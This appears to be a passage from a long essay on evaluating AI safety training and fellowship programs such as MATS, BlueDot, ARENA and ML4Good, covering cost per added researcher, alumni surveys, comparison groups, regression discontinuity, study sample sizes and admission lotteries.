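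A gain of six months is plausible for some fellows. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, says in a testimonial for MATS that he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. At three times the speed, a fellow would learn in 12 weeks what would otherwise take 36, saving about five and a half months. But MATS chose the testimonial, and Larsen went on to found an organization, so he is unlikely to be typical.

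The survey's publication figures suggest much less. If the 10% and the 14% are shares of the 49 people who had published, they represent about five and seven people. I assume six months for each of the five, the minimum for their answer, and three and a half months for each of the seven, the middle of their range. The total is about 55 months, or a little over three weeks for each of the 72 respondents. At the $35,000 per fellow that MATS quoted around that time, this comes to about $550,000 per year gained.

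That would be a very bad price, but publication dates are a poor measure of what Kidd is claiming. They don't show whether a career began sooner, and they leave out the larger group whose paper might never have existed without MATS. They also don't show whether someone who published on the same date had become a much better researcher. It would be more useful to ask alumni when they would have started their present kind of work if MATS had rejected them. Their answers would still be guesses, but about the right quantity. Thirty percent of alumni would have attended with no stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this work.

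If Kidd is right about research leads, speeding one up is worth more than the table shows. Suppose a lead can direct four engineers who would otherwise have nothing useful to do. Starting that lead six months sooner adds half a year of work from each of five people, or 2.5 years of research. If one fellow in ten became such a lead, the gain from leads alone would average a quarter of a year per fellow, at a cost of about $160,000 per year of research. However, MATS's headline figures don't show how many alumni lead projects, and someone else might have directed the engineers. The podcast's account of the job market also only partly supports the argument. The people in highest demand have historically been "Iterators", who develop an existing agenda through experiments, although that is changing as organizations grow and AI coding agents take over more of the engineering.

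The scarcity of mentors makes MATS valuable, but it also means that mentoring takes time from other research. The accounts omit this loss because mentors volunteer. In the winter 2023–24 program, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects. If a senior researcher loses a month of work to save a beginner two months, the field may have gained nothing.

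### Founders and other rare outcomes

Kidd reports that 10% of alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations or teams. In January 2026, MATS counted over 30 of these, including Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs and Apollo Research, whose chief executive says it almost certainly would not exist without the program. Some posts include research teams inside other organizations, while in the post for the ninth program MATS counted only start-ups that were still active. Because the 10% is a share of alumni, three alumni who founded one organization together all count toward it.

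One successful organization can matter more than the rest of a cohort put together, which makes a survey average unreliable. In a hypothetical example, one of the 157 early alumni founds an organization that produces 100 years of useful research, none of which would otherwise have happened, and each of the other 156 gains three months. The true average is 0.89 years per person. At a 46% response rate, the 72 respondents include the founder slightly less than half the time. Their average is 1.6 years if the founder replies and 0.25 if not. The results of many such surveys would be right on average, but MATS can survey these cohorts only a few times, and any one result will be far too high or far too low.

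Evaluators would do better to assess founders separately than to include them in the average. They can investigate thirty organizations one at a time, asking the founders how they met, the funders what they would have paid for instead, and the staff where they would otherwise be working. This also covers founders who ignored the survey, since new organizations are easy to find without it.

Those interviews would affect the estimate more than almost anything else. In the invented example, 157 fellows at $35,000 each cost about $5.5 million. If MATS gets no credit for the organization, the three months gained by everyone else cost about $140,000 per year of research. If there was a 10% chance that the organization would not have existed without MATS, the cost falls to $110,000. At 50%, it falls to $62,000. Two reasonable people could talk to the same founder and disagree about whether the chance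 was 10% or 50%.

MATS can also accelerate the work of founders. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, said in the MATS survey that something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. For an organization of ten people, a year's head start adds at most ten person-years of research, and less if the ten would have spent that year on other useful safety work, as people who join such organizations often would.

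MATS can't save money by admitting only future founders, because it can't identify them. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 program thought 16% of the fellows they assessed could found a safety organization within a year. In the analysis of selection data, information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and founding an organization is presumably harder to predict than a good rating. The cost per founder therefore includes the cost of training fellows who don't become founders. At $40,800 per fellow and a founding rate of 10%, that is about $408,000 per founder, counting those who would have founded an organization without MATS. Kidd compares MATS to an index fund with a few moonshots in it, and he is right that such a portfolio shouldn't be judged only by its typical holding.

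Rare outcomes can also be bad, and alumni don't always know whether theirs was. One told MATS that they probably would not have gone into technical research without the program, and that they were less than 70% sure the change was for the better.

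## What other programs publish: a 2026 audit and ML4Good's assessment

MATS's alumni survey has gaps, but it is among the better evidence that any training program has published. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including AI Safety Camp, BlueDot's courses and the Anthropic Fellows program. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programs. She used AI to find and extract each program's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

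| What a program could publish | Programs that do, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

A search can miss documents, so some of the zeros could be wrong. But several people who run or fund such programs, including Kidd, argued with her in the comments, and none pointed to a comparison group she had overlooked. The number 17 is slightly high because she counts Kairos and its mentorship program SPAR separately.

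MATS is one of the two programs that publish a response rate. The only one that publishes a full cost per outcome is presumably AI Safety Camp, but Arb's estimate combined the results of past camps with the budgets of future ones, so even that entry is doubtful. Thomas-Walters also says that every program that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' self-reports. Arb is a partial exception, since it also checked whether alumni had done research before the camp.

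The audit grades what programs publish, not how well they work. Thomas-Walters acknowledges that most programs are small, move fast and have nobody trained in evaluation, and that evaluation takes time away from teaching. She thinks they could still do a cheap retrospective study, because they already have scores and contact details for rejected applicants.

Her claim that rigor "appears to run inversely to funding" is less well supported. It fits AI Safety Camp, which has little money and published an outside assessment, and BlueDot, which has raised $35 million and publishes very little about its method. But MATS is one of the best-funded programs on the list, and she calls it one of the most transparent.

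### Three placement claims

Thomas-Walters noticed that the strongest numbers tend to appear in the documents with the least supporting detail. LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams do safety research, makes its claim only in recruitment posts, and Talos, a European AI policy fellowship, does so only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report.

| Program | Claim | Denominator | Outcome |
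|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni | Not stated | Have "gone on to work in AI safety/security" |
| Talos | 70% of alumni | 83 people, of whom 58 count | Not specified in the audit |
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates within six months | Not stated | "Impactful roles", undefined |

LASR's wording covers anyone who has worked in the field since the program, so it would include someone who took a six-month contract and then left the field. The missing denominator matters because cohorts have only 12 to 16 people, and one person in a cohort of 14 changes the rate by seven percentage points. The 90% may also refer only to alumni LASR could trace. If LASR had traced 70% of them, the rate for all alumni could be as low as 63%. Applicants can still use the figure to get some idea of where people end up after LASR, but funders can't use it to work out how many of them work in the field because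 of LASR.

Talos does better by reporting both numbers, 58 of 83. If the 83 are everyone who finished the fellowship, then people Talos couldn't trace already count as failures, and the true rate is at least 70%. If Talos left out recent graduates or people who didn't reply, and there were 100 alumni in total, the minimum would be 58%. Talos could settle this by adding a sentence to the appeal that says who the 83 are.

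BlueDot's claim is the hardest to use. An "impactful role" could be a job at a safety organization, a policy post or something outside AI. The percentage also refers to graduates, so dropouts don't lower it. If 60% of those who started a course finished it, 25% of graduates would be 15% of starters.

None of the three claims comes with a cost, so nobody can calculate even a cost per placement from them.

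### An older BlueDot course, with numbers that can be checked

BlueDot has published much better evidence about an earlier course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows up all 342 participants at a cost of about £440 each. Staff used application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles to judge who was already working on AI safety when the course accepted them, and found 18. They then searched for each person online and surveyed the alumni in January 2024. By their count, 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. (BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.)

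That leaves 105 people who entered the field after being accepted. A before-and-after comparison attributes to the course any changes caused by other events in between, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which led many people to think about AI for the first time. BlueDot also divided the 105 by what they had written on their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

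These figures allow something rare in this literature, which is to calculate several measures for one real program. The total cost was about £150,000.

| Measure | People counted | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 342 | £440 |
| Alumni in the field | 123 | £1,200 |
| Alumni who entered after acceptance | 105 | £1,400 |
| Additional entrants, if all 20 needed the course | 20 | £7,500 |
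| Additional entrants, if 11 of the 20 did | 11 | £13,700 |

The last two rows are extrapolated from BlueDot's word "most", with all 85 of the others counted as people who would have got there anyway. If one in ten of them would have given up or gone elsewhere, adding those people to the 20 lowers the cost to about £5,300.

Even £13,700 is near the bottom of Arb's range for AI Safety Camp. The course was probably cheap for what it did, but the comparison is doubtful for two reasons. BlueDot's own staff made the judgment about the 20, and a person with no career plans in January 2022 could easily have found AI safety by another route within two years. The £440 also excludes the cost of any later training, as Arb's figures did.

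Acceleration may be the stronger argument for the course. BlueDot says that the 85 found suitable roles sooner because of it. Even if the course recruited nobody, bringing each of them forward by one month would add about seven years of work, at roughly £21,000 per year. One month is a modest guess, and the resulting cost is well below the $80,000 that Arb used for a year of an existing researcher's time.

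Oddly, the newer claim is much vaguer than the old one. The 25% and 36% figures aren't comparable, since they count different things, and one covers six months and the other about two years. BlueDot could cheaply repeat the 2022 exercise on a random sample of recent participants.

### ARENA's reports

ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills used in technical safety research, publishes a report on each program instead of a single headline figure. It reported that four of the 33 participants in its fourth program had full-time AI safety jobs at the end, and that another 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to.

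Four out of 33 is 12%. Adding the 24 who planned to apply for jobs would give 85%, but those are only intentions, stated at the end of several weeks among like-minded colleagues, when people are about as motivated as they will ever be. Participants rated the value of working at a London hub for safety researchers at 8.9 out of 10, and most often named meeting peers as the best thing they gained. Those answers help the organizers decide whether to keep paying for in-person programs, but a follow-up with the 24 a year later would be more useful to a donor.

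One reader of the reports congratulated ARENA on the four jobs and asked how it had got people through hiring so fast, and what would have happened otherwise. The reader pointed out that without knowing the budget, nobody could tell whether ARENA was cost-effective compared with other programs, and doubted that an all-expenses-paid five-week course was a cheap way for someone to find out that AI safety isn't for them.

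### ML4Good's assessment

Thomas-Walters's audit immediately prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. In a comment on the audit, ML4Good said that the assessment includes a survey response rate, an extrapolation to people who didn't respond, a full cost per outcome and caveats. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

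On Thomas-Walters's criteria, that would put ML4Good ahead of nearly every program she audited. Two of the items are weaker than they may look. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni but after the bootcamps ran. This prevents it from searching the survey answers for a flattering measure, but its staff may already have known what many alumni were doing. A program that knows its alumni tend to do short research projects can define success to include such projects.

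Extrapolating to non-respondents is better than ignoring them, but as with MATS's survey, the result depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. Looking up a few dozen of them online would replace the assumptions with data. ML4Good asks participants to commit to the follow-up surveys before they attend, which should raise the response rate.

The comment lists the assessment's contents but not its results, though earlier figures allow a rough check on what a full cost should include. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, told Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp cost about €30,000 on average and took about 20 people, or €1,500 each. The cheapest cost €22,000 for 20 people, and one at the high end cost about €40,000 for 26, so the cost per person ranged from about €1,100 to €1,550. Teachers, assistants and a cook are the largest expense, followed by the venue.

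Oliveira didn't say whether the average includes ML4Good's two full-time staff. If it doesn't, and each of them costs €60,000 a year, the 12 bootcamps planned for that year would each have to carry another €10,000. The full cost would then be about €2,000 per participant, a third more than the simple division suggests. What that means per additional person in the field depends on how many people each bootcamp adds:

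| Additional people per bootcamp of 20 | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|
| 4 | €10,000 |
| 2 | €20,000 |
| 1 | €40,000 |

To fall within or near Arb's range for AI Safety Camp, each ML4Good bootcamp would therefore have to bring in one or two people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The way ML4Good chooses participants makes that harder than it may seem for an eight-day program with 20 people. Each round attracts 130 to 150 applications, from which ML4Good interviews about 40 people and accepts half of them. Oliveira said that the interview is mostly about motivation and future plans, which count for more than technical background. Someone who can convince an interviewer that they are determined to work in AI safety is likely to do so with or without a bootcamp, so selecting for motivation raises the entry rate without the program as well as the rate with it.

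ML4Good's effort to reach people outside the existing community has the opposite effect. Oliveira called this outreach one of the organization's main difficulties, since it requires finding strangers who are already highly motivated to do good. She also said ML4Good had begun recruiting people with work experience, partly because they are easier to place. That should improve the placement rate, though an experienced engineer or civil servant may also find it easier to switch fields without help.

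According to Oliveira, ML4Good's founder tried hackathons, talks and online courses before settling on bootcamps as the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. That may be right, but a bootcamp place costs about three times what BlueDot spent per participant in 2022, so a bootcamp has to convert about three times as large a share of its participants to match the cost-effectiveness of a course like BlueDot's.

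The cost per outcome also isn't strictly a cost per researcher, because ML4Good (2026) now divides each bootcamp into a technical track and a governance and strategy track, whose participants may go into policy or operations. A funder comparing ML4Good with MATS or AI Safety Camp would have to decide how much to value a policy adviser relative to a researcher.

### What funders see and the public does not

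ML4Good's assessment existed before the public could read it, so other programs may also have evidence they haven't published. One of ML4Good's funders, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), recommended £114,504 for the bootcamps in January 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *ML4Good*, 2025). That would pay for four or five bootcamps at €30,000 each.

Kidd expects that Coefficient Giving has investigated its other large grantees as it has MATS, and he believes these private reviews contributed to its confidence in them. This is plausible, but Kidd's own program passed its review. Outsiders can see only that MATS received funding, which shows that it met some standard, but not how high that standard was or by how much MATS exceeded it.

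The $50 million for Kairos raises the same problem. Thomas-Walters says that Kairos raised it on a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people, though the funder may well have known much more than Kairos published. The public can still work out how many people the grant would have to bring into the field. To match the top of Arb's range, $30,000 per new researcher, Kairos would have to add nearly 1,700. At $200,000 each, a plausible figure for an expensive fellowship, it would have to add 250. Even that is about three times the 80 past participants Kairos has found in full-time jobs so far, some of whom would have been there anyway.

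Kidd initially wrote that an independent analysis of such decisions, by someone other than the funder, isn't necessarily better than the default. In his view, judging a safety program requires a detailed grasp of research and strategy, and Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who have it. He pointed out that experts still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, has been good or bad for safety. An evaluator who counts placements and citations could give a top rating to a program that made AI less safe.

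One critic replied that this was a familiar kind of exceptionalism, in which AI safety organizations decide that the usual rules don't apply to them. The critic argued that Coefficient Giving's job is to choose the best available grants, which is a different task from measuring what a program caused. A second critic thought that people who understand AI safety aren't necessarily good at impact analysis, since very few have trained in it. A third compared the field with global health and called the lack of follow-up close to negligent.

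Both sides are right about different parts of the problem. Deciding whether a new interpretability researcher is worth more than a new policy adviser takes expertise in AI safety, and an outside statistician would have little to add. But someone without that expertise could find out whether a fellowship changed who became a researcher, using application records, career histories and careful statistics. Most of the items missing from Thomas-Walters's table are of this second kind.

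Kidd later conceded that a capable independent team would obviously be preferable and said he would fund a "GiveWell for AI safety" if he didn't have a conflict of interest. His remaining objection is that such a team would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, whom even grantmakers are struggling to hire.

One commenter doubted that evaluation was worth the trouble. They suggested, half in jest, a study of whether hiring impact analysts works, and proposed spending the money instead on a good product manager with a short-term target. They took it as obvious that the programs work, or at least do no harm. But even a program with no effect would take mentors' time and donors' money away from other uses.

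Evaluation is cheap by comparison. Arb charged $10,000 for its assessment, and 1% of the Kairos grant, or $500,000, would pay for 50 at that price. Better assessments would cost more, but even spending the full $500,000 on one good study would pay for itself if the study improved the use of the other 99% by slightly more than 1%.

Publishing the private reviews would cost even less. Someone at Manifund wished that Coefficient Giving would release its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Another commenter wondered whether publication might corrupt the funder's decision-making, for instance if applicants learned what to emphasize. That is a real risk, but the funder's global health staff have already published some of their calculations.

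Coefficient Giving's careers fund found that applicants monitor their outcomes in very different ways, and it is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. Even a short standard would have improved every claim in this section if it required programs to count everyone admitted, check them all at the same interval, define which jobs count, and report total cost alongside the results. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who have agreed to share their information. If enough programs join, it could supply much of the data such a standard would require.

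## Would the participants have entered the field anyway?

The invented program spends $1 million on 50 people, 40 of whom end up in AI safety, and we again assume that 30 of those 40 would have done so anyway. If the organizers selected and congratulated the same 50 people but closed the program without teaching them anything, 30 would still be working in AI safety a few years later. The organizers could then truthfully advertise a placement rate of 60%.

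That 60% is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by whom a program admits rather than by what it does for them. AI safety fellowships can have large selection effects because they reject nearly all applicants. Pivotal, which runs one, says programs like its own accept 1–5% of applicants. A program that picks the most able and motivated 3% of its applicants will pick people with good prospects in the field. As with ML4Good's interviews, choosing more carefully raises both p₁, the entry rate with the program, and p₀, the entry rate without it, so a placement rate may rise only because the program has become better at choosing.

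Kidd says MATS deliberately takes the strongest applicants. He argues they must need the fellowship, because it pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a good safety organization, and anyone with such an offer would presumably take it. This is decent evidence that fellows had no better offer when they accepted. But p₀ concerns where they would have been a year or two later without the fellowship, and a strong applicant with no offer in May might well have one by the following spring.

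Among surveyed MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. This is one direct sign of how determined fellows are, and Thomas-Walters thought it was possibly the most significant finding in the MATS report. In her view, people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

Willingness to attend unpaid shows strong motivation, but it doesn't show that a fellow would have entered the field without MATS. Someone might attend unpaid because the fellowship is their only realistic way in. The answer also depends on savings, since a fellow who needs the stipend to pay rent may be just as determined as one who doesn't. If the 30% who said they would attend unpaid would all have entered the field anyway, and nobody else would have, MATS would have caused 48 of the 78 percentage points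 in the survey's placement rate, or over 60% of its placements. The real share could be far lower, because many of the fellows who wanted a stipend could also have entered the field without MATS.

### How the cost depends on the missing number

In every row of the table below, 40 people from the hypothetical program end up in the field, and only the number who would have entered anyway changes.

| Would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Share of placements caused | Cost per additional researcher |
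|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 40 | 15 | 38% | $67,000 |
| 30 of 40 | 10 | 25% | $100,000 |
| 35 of 40 | 5 | 13% | $200,000 |
| 38 of 40 | 2 | 5% | $500,000 |

Nothing a program normally publishes would tell a donor which row applies.

The same error in p₀ also has a larger effect further down the table. Moving one person from "needed the program" to "would have entered anyway" adds about $5,000 to the cost per additional entrant when the number who would have entered anyway goes from 25 to 26, but about $167,000 when it goes from 37 to 38. Programs that choose the most promising people therefore need the most precise estimates of p₀, and a rough guess is enough only for a program whose participants mostly had no other way into the field.

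### Asking the participants

The cheapest way to estimate p₀ is to ask alumni what they would have done otherwise. Economists have tested how accurately people answer this kind of question by asking it in randomized experiments, where researchers can also measure the true effect.

The results are mostly discouraging. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used data from an experiment on a US job training scheme and found no relationship between how trainees rated the scheme and its measured effects. Trainees gave it more credit if they had received more intensive help, ended up in a better position, or improved their position since starting. A fellow who spent 12 weeks with a mentor and now has a safety job meets all three conditions, whether or not the fellowship made any difference.

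McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in a business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. The winners overestimated how much the money had improved their chance of running a business and how much it had helped the business grow. Their answers also didn't show which groups had benefited most. This second problem is worse for a funder, because an evaluator could correct for a constant exaggeration but not for answers that rank the beneficiaries in the wrong order.

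As a counterexample, Jakiela and her coauthors studied training and cash grants for young people in Africa and found that participants had "remarkably accurate" beliefs about how the programs affected their choice of occupation. Working in AI safety is also a choice of occupation, so alumni may judge a program's effect on that choice better than its effect on the quality of their research. The evidence is still mixed, so an alumni survey is a reasonable source of guesses about p₀ but a poor basis for a precise cost estimate.

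Evaluators can instead judge for themselves whether each participant would have entered the field anyway, as Arb did for AI Safety Camp and BlueDot did for its 2022 course. This keeps alumni's gratitude from biasing the estimate, but makes the estimate depend on the evaluator's guess.

Impact Academy, which trains people for careers it considers high-impact, combined the two methods to evaluate Future Academy, a six-month program that was not specific to AI. Staff scored each fellow's expected career contribution before and after, then multiplied the gain by the share they credited to the program. A hypothetical fellow who rises from 2 to 10, with 10% of the gain credited to the program, adds (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 points. The total across all fellows was 22.8 points, at about $10,000 per point, and around four fellows accounted for most of it. Staff credited the program with about 50% of those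 fellows' gains. If they had used the 10% from their example, those fellows would have counted for a fifth as much.

### Finding a comparison group

A better estimate of p₀ comes from data on non-participants who otherwise resemble the participants. Such people are hard to find, as a study of an effective altruism conference shows.

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, surveyed people who attended EAGxAustralia 2023 and people on its mailing list and in related groups who did not. Both groups answered the same questions around the time of the conference and again six months later, about matters such as how many events they went to, how much they donated and whether they had applied for jobs. The method, called difference in differences, subtracts the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees:

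effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

Fodor and Tidmarsh found only one significant effect across 20 numerical measures, and they didn't believe it was real. Attendees' average donations rose by A$43 while non-attendees' fell by A$1,263, which would imply that the conference increased donations by A$1,306 per person. But the survey asked about the previous six months, and many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June. Only the first survey covered the period when they made their annual donation. The non-attendees included more large donors, so their average fell further.

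From the start, attendees had more friends in the movement than the other group (about 13, compared with five) and had applied for jobs and grants more often. Difference in differences works when groups start at different levels, but only if they would have changed by the same amount without the conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspected that one group was mostly students and the other mostly established professionals, and those groups can easily change at different rates. The same problem would affect any comparison between an AI safety program's fellows and, for example, its newsletter readers.

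Rejected applicants are a more natural comparison because they wanted to join the same program at the same time. Applicants who scored just below the admission threshold resemble those who scored just above it.

Impact Academy published such a comparison, which no program in Thomas-Walters's audit had done. Its *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* followed up with the 30 best rejected applicants who weren't already deeply involved in effective altruism. Fourteen of them answered, encouraged by a $20 gift card.

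Among the fellows, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they expected to do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants. The program's apparent effect is therefore 21 percentage points, but the groups were so small that the margin of error is about 26 points either way. Four of the 25 people who started the program dropped out. If the 92% covers only the 21 who finished, and none of the dropouts made such a change, the rate for everyone who started was 77%, only six points above the rate for the rejected applicants.

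Impact Academy also gave the rejected group final career scores 40% lower than the fellows'. This is weaker evidence, because its staff did the scoring and knew who had attended. They also surveyed the rejected applicants only at the end, so some of the gap may have already existed at admission. Impact Academy acknowledges that its assessment of this group could have been much more rigorous.

An AI safety program could avoid most of these weaknesses by looking up applicants instead of surveying them. Thomas-Walters proposes counting who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which is usually visible on LinkedIn. She notes that programs would need consent or another legal basis to reuse application scores, because they collected them to choose fellows. One commenter on her audit pointed out that a program could run such a study privately and publish it only if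 the result was flattering. To prevent this, the program can publish its outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the data, and have the careers classified by someone who doesn't know who was admitted.

### Regression discontinuity, step by step

Even near-misses scored lower than the people who got in, so a plain comparison will tend to flatter the program. Regression discontinuity is a way to remove that advantage. It works like this:

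1. Put all applicants in order of their scores and mark the admission threshold.
2. At a fixed later date, record whether each applicant works in the field, including those who never attended.
3. Fit a line to the results of applicants above the threshold, and another to the results of those below. Both lines will usually slope upwards, because better applicants do better anyway.
4. Extend both lines to the threshold and measure the gap between them.
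5. Divide the gap by the jump in attendance at the threshold, because some people decline their offers and others get in from below.

As a formula:

effect at the threshold = (Y₊ − Y₋) ÷ (A₊ − A₋)

Suppose that 57% of applicants just above a program's admission threshold later work in AI safety, compared with 48% of those just below it. If 80% of the first group attended the program and 20% of the second did, the effect of attending is the 9-point difference in employment divided by the 0.6 difference in attendance, or 15 percentage points.

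The method assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the threshold. Evaluators can partly check this by looking for an unusual number of scores just above the threshold, which would suggest that reviewers raised the scores of applicants they favored. They can also check that applicants' age, experience and other traits they had before applying don't jump at the threshold.

The method can work even when the threshold isn't arbitrary, as long as the applicant who barely passes resembles the one who barely fails. Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that some programs admit everyone who meets a fixed standard and adjust the cohort size to fit, but thought that the 15th and 16th candidates are usually similar anyway. Noisy scores also make applicants near the threshold more comparable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and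 later rated them again. The two rated strongest the second time had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If reviewers can be that wrong about the best people, luck probably decides much of the order near the threshold.

#### Early-career grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied the method to a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. The country's research council ranks the applicants and funds everyone above a hard threshold. The table compares applicants one or two places below the threshold with those one or two places above.

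| Later outcome | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Grant applicants who scored just above the funding threshold received about €180,000 more in other grants over the next eight years than those just below it. This jump is hard to explain by talent, because no other pair of neighboring ranks differed significantly in how often they won mid-career grants. But there was no similar jump in the winners' publications or citations. An AI safety fellowship could likewise advance participants' careers without measurably improving their research.

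The first row of the table shows a problem with estimating p₀ from near-misses. People who narrowly lost were no more likely to have left academia or the country, but they applied for grants less often. By rough arithmetic, this accounts for between a third and a half of the gap in mid-career grants. Some of the measured effect may therefore be harm to the losers rather than help to the winners. In the formula for cost per additional researcher, p₀ describes a world without the program, where nobody has been rejected by it. If rejection discourages near-misses from working in AI safety, comparing fellows with them will make the program look better than it is. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost a fellowship almost nothing.

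A larger replication found much smaller effects. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 14 grant programs in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The replication estimates that the grant itself caused about 3 of the 11 points in the overall gap and that differences between the applicants caused the rest. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would therefore overstate the grant's effect nearly fourfold.

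#### Start-up accelerators

Start-up accelerators resemble AI safety fellowships more closely, since they take small cohorts for a few months and offer money, workspace and advice. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied Start-Up Chile, which gave about 100 companies per cohort roughly $40,000 each and a shared office. Companies could also pitch for a place in a school that offered monthly coaching and introductions to useful people, and about a fifth of those that pitched got in.

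The two stages had separate thresholds. For the basic program, outside judges ranked the applicants and the organizers usually took the top 100, with many exceptions. Ranking above the threshold raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. For the school, judges scored a five-minute pitch, and the staff generally rejected companies that scored below 3.6. Reaching that score raised the chance of admission by about 52 percentage points. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no bunching of scores at either threshold. Companies just above 3.6 were more likely to have already raised money, mostly from friends and family, but adjusting for this did not change the results.

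The study found no evidence that the cash and office space helped companies raise money, grow or survive. Adding the school tripled the capital companies raised, from about $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled their staff from 0.9 employees to 1.8.

The finding about cash is less certain than the one about the school. Step 5 divides the gap by the jump in attendance, 0.16, which multiplies any random error by about six, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from cash. Even so, the design tested the parts of a program separately. A fellowship could spend its money better if it learned that only its mentoring mattered, or only its stipend.

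The study also shows that evaluators can measure results without surveys. Only 9% of applicants answered the survey, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee collected results for all 3,258 applicants from LinkedIn, Facebook and a business database.

MATS has only recently become easy to study in this way. It first reviewed applications centrally for its summer 2026 cohort. Before that, each research stream reviewed its own, so each cohort had dozens of separate cutoffs instead of one. An evaluator could still combine them by counting how many places each applicant ranked above or below their stream's cutoff, much as Bol and colleagues did with the Dutch grants.

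### How many people a study needs

Most cohorts are too small for any of these comparisons to give a clear answer. Suppose that 60% of a program's fellows enter the field, and that 45% of them would have done so without it. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). The study therefore needs n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 fellows and 170 near-misses. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, ARENA about 30 and LASR Labs 12 to 16.

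For the invented program, the number depends heavily on how well the program works:

| Would have entered anyway | Cost per additional researcher | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 40 | $67,000 | 36 |
| 30 of 40 | $100,000 | 79 |
| 35 of 40 | $200,000 | 290 |
| 38 of 40 | $500,000 | 1,680 |

A study of one large cohort could confirm that a program is excellent, but it couldn't distinguish a poor program from a useless one. With 50 people per group, the estimated effect for the program in the last row would be about 4 percentage points, give or take 16. That result would not be statistically significant, but this would be a bad reason to close the program.

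Fodor and Tidmarsh's conference study ended up with only 78 people. A commenter calculated that a study of that size had a 23% chance of detecting an effect equivalent to about one attendee in five moving up a step on the survey's scales, and that it would have needed about 200 people per group to detect it reliably. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on the typical attendee, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

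Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score. It needs four times as many as a randomized trial if applicants are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold and the outcome has a linear relationship with score. Comparing 60% with 45% would then take about 680 people per group, even if everyone above the threshold attends and nobody below it does.

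One way to reduce the number of fellows needed is to compare them with more rejected applicants, who are plentiful. With three near-misses for every fellow, a simple comparison of 60% with 45% needs about 113 fellows instead of 170, so one MATS cohort would be enough. But the evaluator then has to go further down the list, to applicants who resemble the fellows less.

The other is to combine programs or cohorts. Anthropic has had over 200 fellows since early 2025, and the field's research fellowships together expected at least 2,000 graduates in 2026. A combined study could reach 680 per group within a year or two if enough programs shared data on applicants near their thresholds. It would estimate the average effect across the programs, which is less useful to a donor choosing between two of them but much better than having no measured value of p₀.

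### Admitting people at random

A lottery produces the cleanest comparison. If a program has 100 places and 200 applicants it would accept, it can fill the places by drawing names. The admitted and rejected applicants will then differ only by chance, and the results will apply to everyone in the draw instead of only to those at the admission threshold.

Organizations close to the field have already run trials of this kind. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a trial of an hour-long advice call and another of a nine-week online course. The organization preregistered both designs and saw the results as tentative evidence that the services helped, though it warned of methodological difficulties. Advice calls are much easier to assign by lottery than fellowship places, but the nine-week course is similar in length to some AI safety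 programs.

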